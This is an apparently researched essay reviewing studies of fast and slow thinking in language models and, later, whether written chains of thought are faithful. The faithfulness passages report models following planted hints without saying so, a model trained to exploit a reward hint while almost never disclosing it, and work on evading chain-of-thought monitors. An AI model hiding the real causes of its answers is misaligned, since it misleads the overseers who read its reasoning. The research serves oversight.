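If a language model's immediate answers work like human intuition, they should be wrong on the same questions and in the same way as people's. People who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong usually answer 10 cents, so a model that answers 10 cents resembles them more than one that answers 37 cents. If written steps work like human deliberation, they should make this error less common. Researchers have tested both predictions, and later experiments have looked for signs of two kinds of thinking in tasks involving shopping, stereotypes and long puzzles.

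### Trick questions

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The preprint dates from 2022 and the journal version from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The main test had 150 new puzzles of three sorts:

- A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but 40 cents is tempting.
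- Seven people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. Four people need 7 hours for 4 jackets, but 4 hours is tempting.
- A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, but 30 is tempting.

The researchers also gave the questions to 500 people and dropped 45 who said they had used a language model or other outside help. They called the tempting wrong answers "intuitive" and counted other wrong answers separately.

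| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they could barely parse the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered one question with "a lot". As the models grew, they made fewer odd errors and more intuitive ones, until davinci-003 gave the tempting answer more often than people did. With ChatGPT, the intuitive errors largely disappeared.

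ChatGPT also usually showed some working, in 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies and about 85% of ChatGPT-4's, whereas davinci-003 gave only an answer. To test whether this working mattered, the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra. Its intuitive errors fell by 51 percentage points, but its correct answers rose by only 23 because it made more errors of other kinds.

They also asked the two chat models for the shortest possible answer, with no explanation. ChatGPT-4 made a few more errors, mostly the tempting ones, as dual-process theory would predict. Its accuracy fell by seven or eight points, which is similar to the ten points that constraints on deliberation took off people's accuracy in the large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll. But ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed, so this is fairly weak evidence for a general resemblance between models and people.

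### Correct answers without working

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT has "well-developed intuitions". They liken the production of each word to System 1, so they also treat a correct answer given without written reasoning as System 1. This is compatible with De Neys's view that practice can make the right answer automatic in people.

Psychologists support this claim about people with experiments that use deadlines and memory loads, but the claim about ChatGPT depends only on the absence of text. Only one of the human participants wrote down their reasoning, so by the same standard nearly everyone who answered correctly did so by intuition, including anyone who silently worked through the algebra. A single pass can also contain an intermediate conclusion, as Lindsey and colleagues showed with Texas and Austin. The experiment can't show whether ChatGPT-4 subtracted $1 from $1.40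 in its early layers and halved the result in later ones, or recognised the pattern and produced 20 cents in some other way.

The result also leaves System 1 with little content as a category, because it includes both davinci-003's wrong answers and ChatGPT-4's right ones. Knowing that an answer comes from System 1 no longer helps predict whether it will be 40 cents or 20. The label means only that the model answered without writing out any reasoning, which an observer could already see. A researcher may define "intuitive" that way, but she can't then assume that psychologists' findings about human intuition apply to the model.

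### Memorised puzzles and learned templates

A model may do well on a famous puzzle because the answer was in its training text. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new puzzles to prevent this, but puzzles of the same type differed in little besides their objects and numbers. A model could have learned a template, such as "subtract, then halve", and applied it whether the puzzle was about cameras or potatoes.

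Davinci-003 could learn such templates from solved examples. Two examples raised its accuracy on the jacket puzzles from 2% to 92%. These puzzles are the easiest to learn because the answer is always the number of hours given in the question. The doubling puzzles took seven examples to reach 92%, and the price puzzles took thirty to reach about 78%. Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT was probably trained on enough similar puzzles to answer them directly.

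One way to check would be to remove the trap from the puzzle but keep the wording similar. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball does cost 10 cents. A model that answers 5 cents has learned a response to puzzles that look like this one, and its earlier correct answers would deserve less credit.

Templates are less likely to explain the answers to another fifty questions, each of which contains a false assumption. One asks where on their bodies whales have their gills. The researchers counted a model's answer as an intuitive error only if the model gave the relevant fact correctly when asked about it separately. Davinci-003 made intuitive errors on 72% of these questions and people on 64%, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly, usually without written steps.

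Prompt wording might explain much of this difference. When the researchers added an instruction to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, davinci-003's correct answers rose from 18% to 54%. The older model could evidently detect many of the errors but usually didn't point them out. People sometimes do the same. Someone asked "Who designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid?" may notice that the church is in Barcelona and still answer "Gaudí", because she can tell what the speaker wants to know. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, which may have taught it to correct such questions. If so, the gap between the models is partly a difference in how often they point out errors they can detect.

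*Decoding Stumpers* (Goldstein, Havin and colleagues, 2023) tested four OpenAI models on 76 riddles that tend to leave people with no answer. In one, Alex is Bobbie's blood relative and Bobbie is Charlie's, but Alex and Charlie are not related. The solution is that Alex and Charlie could be Bobbie's parents. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved about 58% of the riddles on average, compared with 38% for people. When the set was enlarged with two reworded versions of each riddle, the two models' score fell to 43%. The drop would make sense if they had memorised some of the originals, but nobody had checked whether people found the new versions equally easy.

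Memorisation is a poor explanation for another of their results. When given a right and a wrong solution to choose between, people who had solved the riddle always chose correctly, as did 64% of those who had failed. The models averaged 41%, which is worse than chance. Goldstein and colleagues regard checking a solution as a simple System 2 task. People did better at it than at solving the riddle, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse. A model can therefore outscore people on a test of insight even if the tasks that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

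### Training and settings

Researchers can also make a model more "intuitive" or more "deliberate" and see what else changes. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained some versions of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to prefer System 1 answers and others to prefer System 2 answers. They took ten biases and mental shortcuts from Kahneman's book, and an expert wrote a question for each with both kinds of answer. GPT-4o expanded these into 2,000 questions, and the expert revised about a fifth of the responses. For a question about whether the reader expects to ace an interview, the System 1 answer is a confident yes, while the System 2 answer recommends thorough preparation.

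System 2 training generally helped with arithmetic. On a set of addition and subtraction problems, it raised Llama's accuracy from 82% to about 90%, while System 1 training lowered it to about 81%. On a set of simple equations, System 2 training raised the score from 91% to 94%, while System 1 training lowered it to 77% or 87%, depending on the training method. On harder school word problems, the two kinds of model differed by less than three points.

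System 1 models also did better than System 2 models at common sense, as Ziabari and colleagues report, but System 1 training added at most 1.4 points to Llama's original scores. The largest gap between the two, about seven points, was on questions that require a model to combine everyday facts. Nearly all of that gap arose because System 2 training with one method had made Llama worse. With the other method, the gap was under half a point. The Mistral results add little support, because the model's listed baseline on one of the two commonsense tests doesn't match its reported gains.

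Some of the System 2 models' gain in arithmetic may have come from writing longer answers, since a model can use written tokens to compute. The System 2 answers in the training data were originally much longer, so the researchers had GPT-4o even out the lengths, to averages of 82 and 84 tokens. But the trained System 2 models still wrote longer final answers to the test questions. Holding both versions to the same number of tokens would show how much of the gain came from the extra text.

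The training also seems unlikely to have taught step-by-step thinking. The two sorts of answer differ mainly in how cautious they are, and advice to prepare for an interview, though sensible, is not a derivation. It is therefore not surprising that the System 2 models later used more words like "might". The effect on arithmetic is more interesting because it suggests that these models have learned some association between cautious phrasing and careful calculation. The researchers also trained seven intermediate models on mixtures of the two sorts of answer, and accuracy changed smoothly as the proportions changed. Mixed training would probably produce mixed behaviour whether a model had one mechanism or two, so this result doesn't show that fast and slow thinking lie on a spectrum.

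Users of newer models can often switch reasoning off or turn it up. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used this setting to study agents that operate a web browser. They adapted a human experiment on nudges, which are small changes in how options appear that steer people without removing any choice. Each of 3,600 agents bought six products in a simulated grocery shop, choosing each one from a pair. Some agents saw a neutral page, while others saw one product already selected or labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with it set high.

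The researchers predicted in advance that reasoning would weaken the effect of preselecting a product, because accepting a preselected product requires no reflection. They also predicted that reasoning would strengthen the effect of a satisfaction label, because a label works only on someone who takes it into account. Both predictions were correct on average. Agents chose the preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with it, and the labelled product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. On neutral pages, they chose the target product about half the time, as expected.

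The models behind these averages differed widely. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from keeping the preselected product 84% of the time to 48%, which is about chance. That change alone would lower the six-model average by six points. The rise for the satisfaction label is hard to interpret because there was little room for one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose the labelled product every time with reasoning on and off.

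The evidence that people show this pattern is weaker than the successful predictions suggest. In the original experiment with people, both nudges worked, but enjoying effortful thinking made only a weak and inconsistent difference. People who enjoyed it were slightly less likely to accept the default. The agents therefore fit the theory better than the people did. Halimeh and colleagues also rightly note that switching on a model's reasoning is not the same as comparing people with different habits of thought.

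The results can also be explained without a second system. In the prompt, the user was planning a meal for friends, but there was no information about what they liked to eat. A satisfaction rating is a fairly good reason to buy a product, so an agent that weighs reasons more carefully will pay more attention to it and less to an already ticked box, which gives no good reason to buy. To find out whether reasoning makes agents more suggestible, researchers could put the label on a product that the user has asked the agent to avoid. If agents with reasoning on still bought it more often than agents with reasoning off, the dual-process reading would look much stronger.

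### Stereotypes in word associations

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, looked for the two systems in how knowledge is organised. They built networks of words from three sources. Free association, in which someone sees "doctor" and answers "sick" or "hospital", represented System 1. Dictionary definitions and category relations, such as "a cardiologist is a doctor", represented System 2.

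One experiment measured gender bias by starting from a word such as "man" or "woman" and simulating how activation spreads along the links between words in a network. If "doctor" receives 0.3 units of activation from "man" but only 0.2 from "woman", the network contains a stereotype. The experiment tested 172 words for traits, professions, home and career, and arts and sciences. In the human data, bias was stronger in free associations than in definitions and categories on all four topics. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, didn't show this pattern. Their bias went up or down depending on the topic, and sometimes ran in opposite directions within a single network.

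The models therefore did not show the human pattern, but the comparison was not quite even. Thousands of volunteers supplied the human associations, while the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a large reference database of English. Each model had to produce all three kinds of data itself. Asked for the opposite of "chair", the models tended to answer "table". Abramski and colleagues take such answers as a sign that the models mix up categories with associations. But volunteers who had to answer the same prompt might also say "table", while a reference work can leave the entry blank. Abramski and colleagues also acknowledge that different prompts could have produced different networks.

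A fairer experiment would ask the same people for associations, definitions and categories, using the prompts given to the models. Even then, it would measure what people and models know about words rather than how quickly or carefully they think. This experiment did not put anyone under time pressure or switch a model's reasoning on or off.

### Long puzzles and the fall in effort

The most public of these disputes concerns a failure of slow thinking. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The other puzzles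 involve swapping checkers, getting people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, to versions that didn't reason at length. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models sometimes found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning helped. On large ones, both kinds of model failed completely. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models tested date from early 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

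Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objects to the design of the experiment. (The comment credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The clearest error is in the river-crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers when the boat holds three. The researchers included such cases and scored every answer to them as a failure, so even a model that correctly said the task was impossible would have failed.

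Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and 12 is the most disks that fit within the 64,000-token limit. But most of the models failed before reaching 9 disks, which need 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early by choice. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some attempts, but a few such remarks can't show why the models failed in general.

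Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though Lawsen admits that the number of trials was small. The result shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they had worked it out themselves, since the program is a standard exercise that probably appeared many times in their training data. The result also leaves open whether they could carry out the method for hundreds of moves.

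*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) accepts that the models stopped trying and argues that people do the same. In experiments from the 1960s, people's pupils widened as they memorised longer strings of digits, then began to shrink at around seven digits, when the task became too hard. Reasoning models also write more tokens as difficulty increases, then fewer after a peak at around seven or eight disks. On this view, the models sensibly withdraw effort when success looks unlikely. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes comparing token counts with pupil measurements. It also reports that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in a replication, attributed some of the failures to poor design but found that models still struggled with harder puzzles.

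Two curves that rise and then fall are weak evidence of a common cause, because many things follow that pattern. A model might write less about a large puzzle because it has learned to abbreviate long lists, or because it fixed on an early mistake and never recovered. Neither explanation involves weighing the effort of continuing against the chance of success.

The paper also suggests that periods of "rest" might restore a model's performance. A pause changes nothing in an ordinary language model, which has no internal activity between one token and the next. Deleting part of its earlier text might help, but that would be closer to starting afresh than to resting. A better test would keep the puzzle the same and vary how solvable it appears. Researchers could tell a model that most other models solve the puzzle, or that none ever has. If it wrote more in the first case than in the second,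 while its accuracy on easier puzzles didn't change, that would give some support to the comparison with human effort.

### Copied errors and shared causes

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may make human errors simply because they copy them. A review titled *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, the same title as Hagendorff's paper, leaves open whether the models' biases come from processes like ours or are mainly a by-product of the data and the training. Even a copied error has a human cause in a loose sense, because human intuition produced the original, but a model that copies the error hasn't made it in the same way.

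Researchers could test whether a language model copies the tempting wrong answers to puzzles like the bat and ball from its training text or produces them because of the way it calculates. They would remove such puzzles and discussions of them from the text, train a new model on what remained, and give it new puzzles of the same kind. If the tempting answers disappeared, the original model had probably copied them. If the new model still gave them, the errors would have to come from the way it calculates.

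The next step would be to test whether the model makes the mistake that Oaksford suspects in people. If it does, it should represent 40 cents internally as the difference between the total and the extra dollar, and then fail to halve it. Methods like those of Lindsey and colleagues might show whether this happens. If changing the model's representation of the difference changed its wrong answer to match, the error would come from the subtraction rather than from a memory of how people answer.

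The model should also show the less obvious signs that accompany the human error. For example, people are less confident when they fall for a trap, and a language model's probabilities can be compared with that confidence. When the model gets a trap question wrong, it should give the correct answer more probability than it gives comparable wrong answers on questions without a trap. Its probabilities should also be most evenly divided on the puzzles that make people most uneasy. If a model that had never read about such puzzles produced all these results, it would be hard to argue that its errors resemble human ones only superficially.

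## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

"Discursive" also suggests reasoning that one person can state and another can check. The neighbour who worked out 17 × 24 can give 340 and 68 as her reasons, and a language model that writes out its steps seems to do the same. But there are three separate claims to make about the model's steps: that it wrote them, that they helped cause its answer, and that they describe what caused it.

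Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24 and mentions in passing that the answer is 418. The model writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78, then totals them to 418. The written steps may well have helped cause the answer, since 340 and 78 add up to 418. But if the model wrote 78 instead of 68 because of the user's remark, the steps leave out the most important cause. An explanation can also be accurate without having helped cause the answer, as when a woman multiplies in her head and afterwards explains exactly how she did it.

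Researchers call stated reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. A faithful account can be a poor argument, as when someone who guessed says "I guessed".

### Altering the chain

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought helped to cause an answer by changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes too. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and rewording the steps. With the sum, researchers could stop the model after 340 and ask for the total, or change 68 to 78 and let it continue. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that how much the chain mattered varied substantially from task to task.

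*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between cutting a chain short, which shows whether the model needs it, and inserting an error, which shows whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. The two tests can give different results. If the chain is changed to say that 17 × 4 is 78, a model that could have done the calculation without writing anything may still copy the 78 into its total. A model that needs the chain may correct the error, as a careful person would, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the chain was unused.

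These methods also don't detect causes that are missing from the chain. If a researcher changed the false 78 back to 68, the model would probably answer 408. The researcher would then know that the chain affected the total, but would learn nothing about the remark that produced the 78.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer, researchers supply a cause themselves. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The models answered each question with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and an answer key that someone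 had obtained without permission. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives the rate as under 20%, which fits many of the individual settings but not these averages.) The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models mentioned the hint less often on the harder GPQA questions. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a planted hint instead of solving the problem. The model learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its chains.

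A rate of 25% doesn't mean that Claude lied in the other 75% of cases, since the prompt asked it to answer a question, not to list everything that influenced it. A student who sees the answer key and then writes a valid proof might not mention the key for the same reason. But the omission still misleads anyone who reads the reasoning to learn why the model chose its answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint 70% of the time overall. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 75%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed.

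The method of judging makes a surprisingly large difference to measured faithfulness. For the main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure first searched the chain for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models by the second procedure, at 99%, but seventh by Sonnet's judgement, at 68%. For hints about a professor's opinion, the second procedure gave 97% and Sonnet gave 54%. Presumably many chains mentioned that a professor favoured some answer and then gave other grounds for it, which discloses the hint but not its influence. A "faithfulness rate" can measure disclosure of either one.

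Some of the chains of thought that don't mention the hint might be accurate. Young counts the hint as the cause of every switch to the hinted answer, but a model about equally likely to give either of two answers might switch after any change to the prompt.

### Hints that take work to use

The hints in these experiments were easy to use, since the model only had to copy a letter. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that hints that are harder to use would show up in the written reasoning. If a model can settle on its answer in a single forward pass, its chain of thought may be a rationalisation that leaves out the real reason, but if it needs written steps to reach the answer, at least some of the work has to appear in the text. Their experiments supported this, but only for Google's Gemini models.

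In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models from six families. Each model received 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer correctly. The researchers added hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated that answer in a tag near the question, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without saying so, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint.

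For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints but nearly always said so. A few models, including gpt-oss-120b, rarely followed even a simple hint without saying so, which left little room for a drop.

This result is consistent with the finding that models were less forthcoming on harder questions, because both depend on whether the model can use the hidden influence without writing anything down. A simple hint saves the model work on a hard question, but a complex hint adds work that the model may have to write out.

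Needing written steps to decode complex hints doesn't fully explain why models disclose them, though. Dhoot and colleagues devised more kinds of complex hint and measured how much each model needed written steps to decode them by comparing its accuracy with and without a chain of thought. For hints that involved multiplying large numbers, a chain added at most 12 points to Opus 4.8's accuracy but 44 to 56 points to GPT-5.5's. Models usually disclosed even the hints they could have decoded silently, and for every kind of complex hint, each model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Models may simply tend to remark on strange arithmetic in a prompt. If so, part of their openness is a habit, which training could remove more easily than a need. The experiment also can't show whether a model was unable to decode a hint or decided against using it.

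OLMo-3's developers have published copies of the model from several stages of training, and these show how such habits can change. After it was trained to imitate example answers, OLMo-3 followed simple hints more often than at any other stage, but it was also the most open about doing so. It often worked out the correct answer, wrote that the hinted answer was different, and stated that it would give the hinted one anyway. The next stage trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. It then followed fewer hints but concealed more of the ones it followed. It reworked its argument until it reached the hinted answer, then presented the result as its own insight. This is the 418 case, and here the chain even looks like careful reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues don't claim that other models develop in the same way.

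### What a model could say but doesn't write

Before a model writes anything, its internal state can reveal an influence on its answer. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal states whether it would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the written reasoning began predicted this as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied afterwards did better. However, a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

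Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal state that it could put into words. Their main subject was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked how a small change to the vector at one layer and position would, on average, change the final-layer vectors from which the model picks its words. For layer *l*, they calculated

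*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)],

where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the vector at layer *l* and position *t*, *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and E is an average over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an internal vector by *J*ₗ, and then by the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores, gives a ranked list of words that the vector disposes the model to say. The averaging matters because it removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and call the part of the internal state that a few of these word vectors can reproduce the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

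When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" vector with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps show that the model was using the intermediate word, which a probe alone would not show.

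The model did some tasks without using the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines in the right places with no number visible in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the reply.

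Finding a word in the lens therefore doesn't prove that it caused the answer, just as the presence of written reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning did. "Spanish" was equally visible when the model continued the passage and when it named an author, but the word affected the output only when the model named an author.

The experiments also suggest that some unwritten steps, such as "spider", are in a form the model could report, while others, such as its running measure of line length, usually aren't. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still classify text and recall simple facts, but its accuracy on problems with a hidden step fell to almost zero. Suppression did much less damage on school mathematics problems if the model could write out its working. A written chain apparently serves some of the same functions as the J-space, which would explain how it can be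 part of the reasoning and still leave things out.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, that some of its lists make no sense to a human reader, and that nobody can yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They built the lens to find words a model is ready to output, so its connection with verbal reports partly follows from its design, and its connection with silent reasoning is more surprising. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar projection at every token of a chain of thought to train a detector of unfaithful reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) takes up whether a store of reportable content amounts to consciousness, which this section doesn't need to settle.

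### People's reports of their own reasons

People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why they had chosen a pair, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had affected them when the experimenter suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying common theories about its causes, much as an onlooker would. Such an explanation can be right, but only when the theory happens to fit the case.

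Later critics accepted that such errors happen but disputed their significance. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that many of the effects appear only when an experimenter compares groups, while each participant has experienced just one condition. A language model with a hint in its prompt is in a similar situation, because it has no access to the answer it would have given without the hint. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that position may not have influenced the shoppers directly. The shoppers may have looked from left to right and preferred each pair to the previous one unless it seemed worse. A shopper who said that the final pair felt best could then have been telling the truth about her immediate reason.

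K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people are fairly reliable when they say aloud what they are attending to while they work on a problem. They are less reliable when someone later asks them why they did something, because they may have to infer the answer. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, since the model produces it before answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, was answering a later question about how it had added when it said that it had carried the 1. But the comparison is imperfect, because the chain is part of the model's reasoning as well as a report of it, and training may have shaped it to please a reader.

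In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves and convince others. This would help explain why people are easily satisfied with their own arguments but demanding about other people's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, asked people to solve reasoning problems and defend their answers, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from somebody else. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to do so when their original answer had been wrong.

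Mercier and Sperber may underrate solitary reasoning, since someone adding 340 and 68 on scrap paper has nobody to convince. But Trouche's experiment suggests that an argument can be useful to a critic even if it is little evidence of how its author reached the conclusion.

### Why a show of deliberation wins trust

*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies in which participants rated imaginary people who solved complex problems either by following their intuition or by reflecting at length. Participants rated the deliberate ones as better and smarter reasoners and were more willing to take their advice, even when both had the same stated accuracy of 95%. This preference appeared in samples from France and India. It also held when participants had only about six seconds to respond and had to remember a visual pattern, so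 it seems to be largely intuitive itself.

Participants in one study could bet on which of four people would solve a problem, and 77% backed the accurate deliberator and 22% the accurate intuitive thinker. These bets are less clearly irrational than the ratings, because the study described the accuracy of both only as "very high". A participant could reasonably have guessed that the deliberator was slightly more accurate.

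ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 gave ratings very similar to people's, differing by about half a point on an 11-point scale. De Neys and Raoelison think the models picked up the preference for deliberate thinkers from their training text. They warn that an adviser, human or machine, could gain undeserved trust by presenting its advice as the product of deliberation. That seems plausible, but all the characters in the studies were people. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, that researchers still need to find out how showing a long chain of thought affects trust in a model. The preference probably also has limits, since needing to deliberate over a sum as easy as 5 + 5 doesn't make a person look smart.

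### When to believe stated reasons

AI developers read chains of thought to notice when a model is misbehaving, and they report limits to what this can reveal. A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need the chain to show how the model reached it. If a model gives 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408, anyone can check the steps, and the answer is right even if the model recalled 408 and the steps played no part in producing it. Readers can also check a proof or run a program, and it is reasonable to trust an answer checked in these ways, whoever or whatever gave it.

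Most advice is harder to check. If a model recommends one job applicant over another and cites her experience, a manager can confirm that she has the experience but not that it led to the recommendation. The model may have responded to her name, or to signs that the manager liked her. A human recruiter who gave the same reason might also be wrong about what led to the choice. Calling either of them "discursive" means only that they went through steps or gave reasons, which does not show that the reasons they gave include the decisive one.

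The manager can learn more by changing the application. She can swap the names, delete the line about experience, and see whether the recommendation changes. With a model, she can do this hundreds of times, starting afresh each time. But the recruiter will remember the first application, so she would have to compare many recruiters, which would tell her about recruiters in general but little about this one.

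## Other ways to describe the differences

Some researchers have proposed narrower descriptions than "intuitive" and "discursive". Each covers one difference, such as how much of the work was done before the question was asked. Several are also pairs of opposites, but they are more clearly defined, and a few come with an experiment that can tell the two sides apart.

### Fresh and reused computation

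The woman who remembers 408 once worked it out or learned it from someone who had, and she now reuses that work. Computer scientists call this amortised computation, after the accounting practice of spreading a cost over many years. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes algorithms that do much of their computing in advance to answer a wide range of later questions quickly.

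The opposite is a memoryless procedure, which treats every question as new. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, point out that it would work just as hard the second time someone asked for 17 × 24 as the first. They doubt that brains work like this. One of their examples is a blotchy picture of a dalmatian, which most people find very hard to make out at first but recognise instantly every time they look after they have found the dog.

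People rarely face exactly the same question twice, so reusing part of an old answer in a new one is more useful than repeating the whole answer. Gershman and Goodman tested whether people do this by showing 146 participants a chain of command in which an enemy was bribing the officers. The general defects with probability 0.5. Any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if his superior stays loyal. One question told participants what two junior officers had done and asked about their superior. If both juniors had defected, for example, the chance that the superior had too would be 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. A harder question added another officer's choice and asked about the general. Someone who had already worked out the probability for the superior could reuse it and skip part of the calculation.

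Half the participants answered the easier question before the harder one, and half after. When the easier question came first, answers to it correlated weakly with answers to the harder one, about the general (the correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation). When it came second, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people who had already answered the easier question were also relatively quick on the harder one. A control question with no reusable part showed no significant correlation in either group, so reuse is the most likely explanation.

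Reuse is a matter of degree. The neighbour who works out 17 × 24 also reuses her times tables and a method from school. "Intuitive" can describe reusing either an answer or a method. Remembering that 17 × 24 is 408 doesn't give the answer to 17 × 26. By contrast, the small model that Deng and colleagues trained to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps could multiply pairs it had never seen. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such pairs, so it can't have memorised all the products.

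### Stored values and planning

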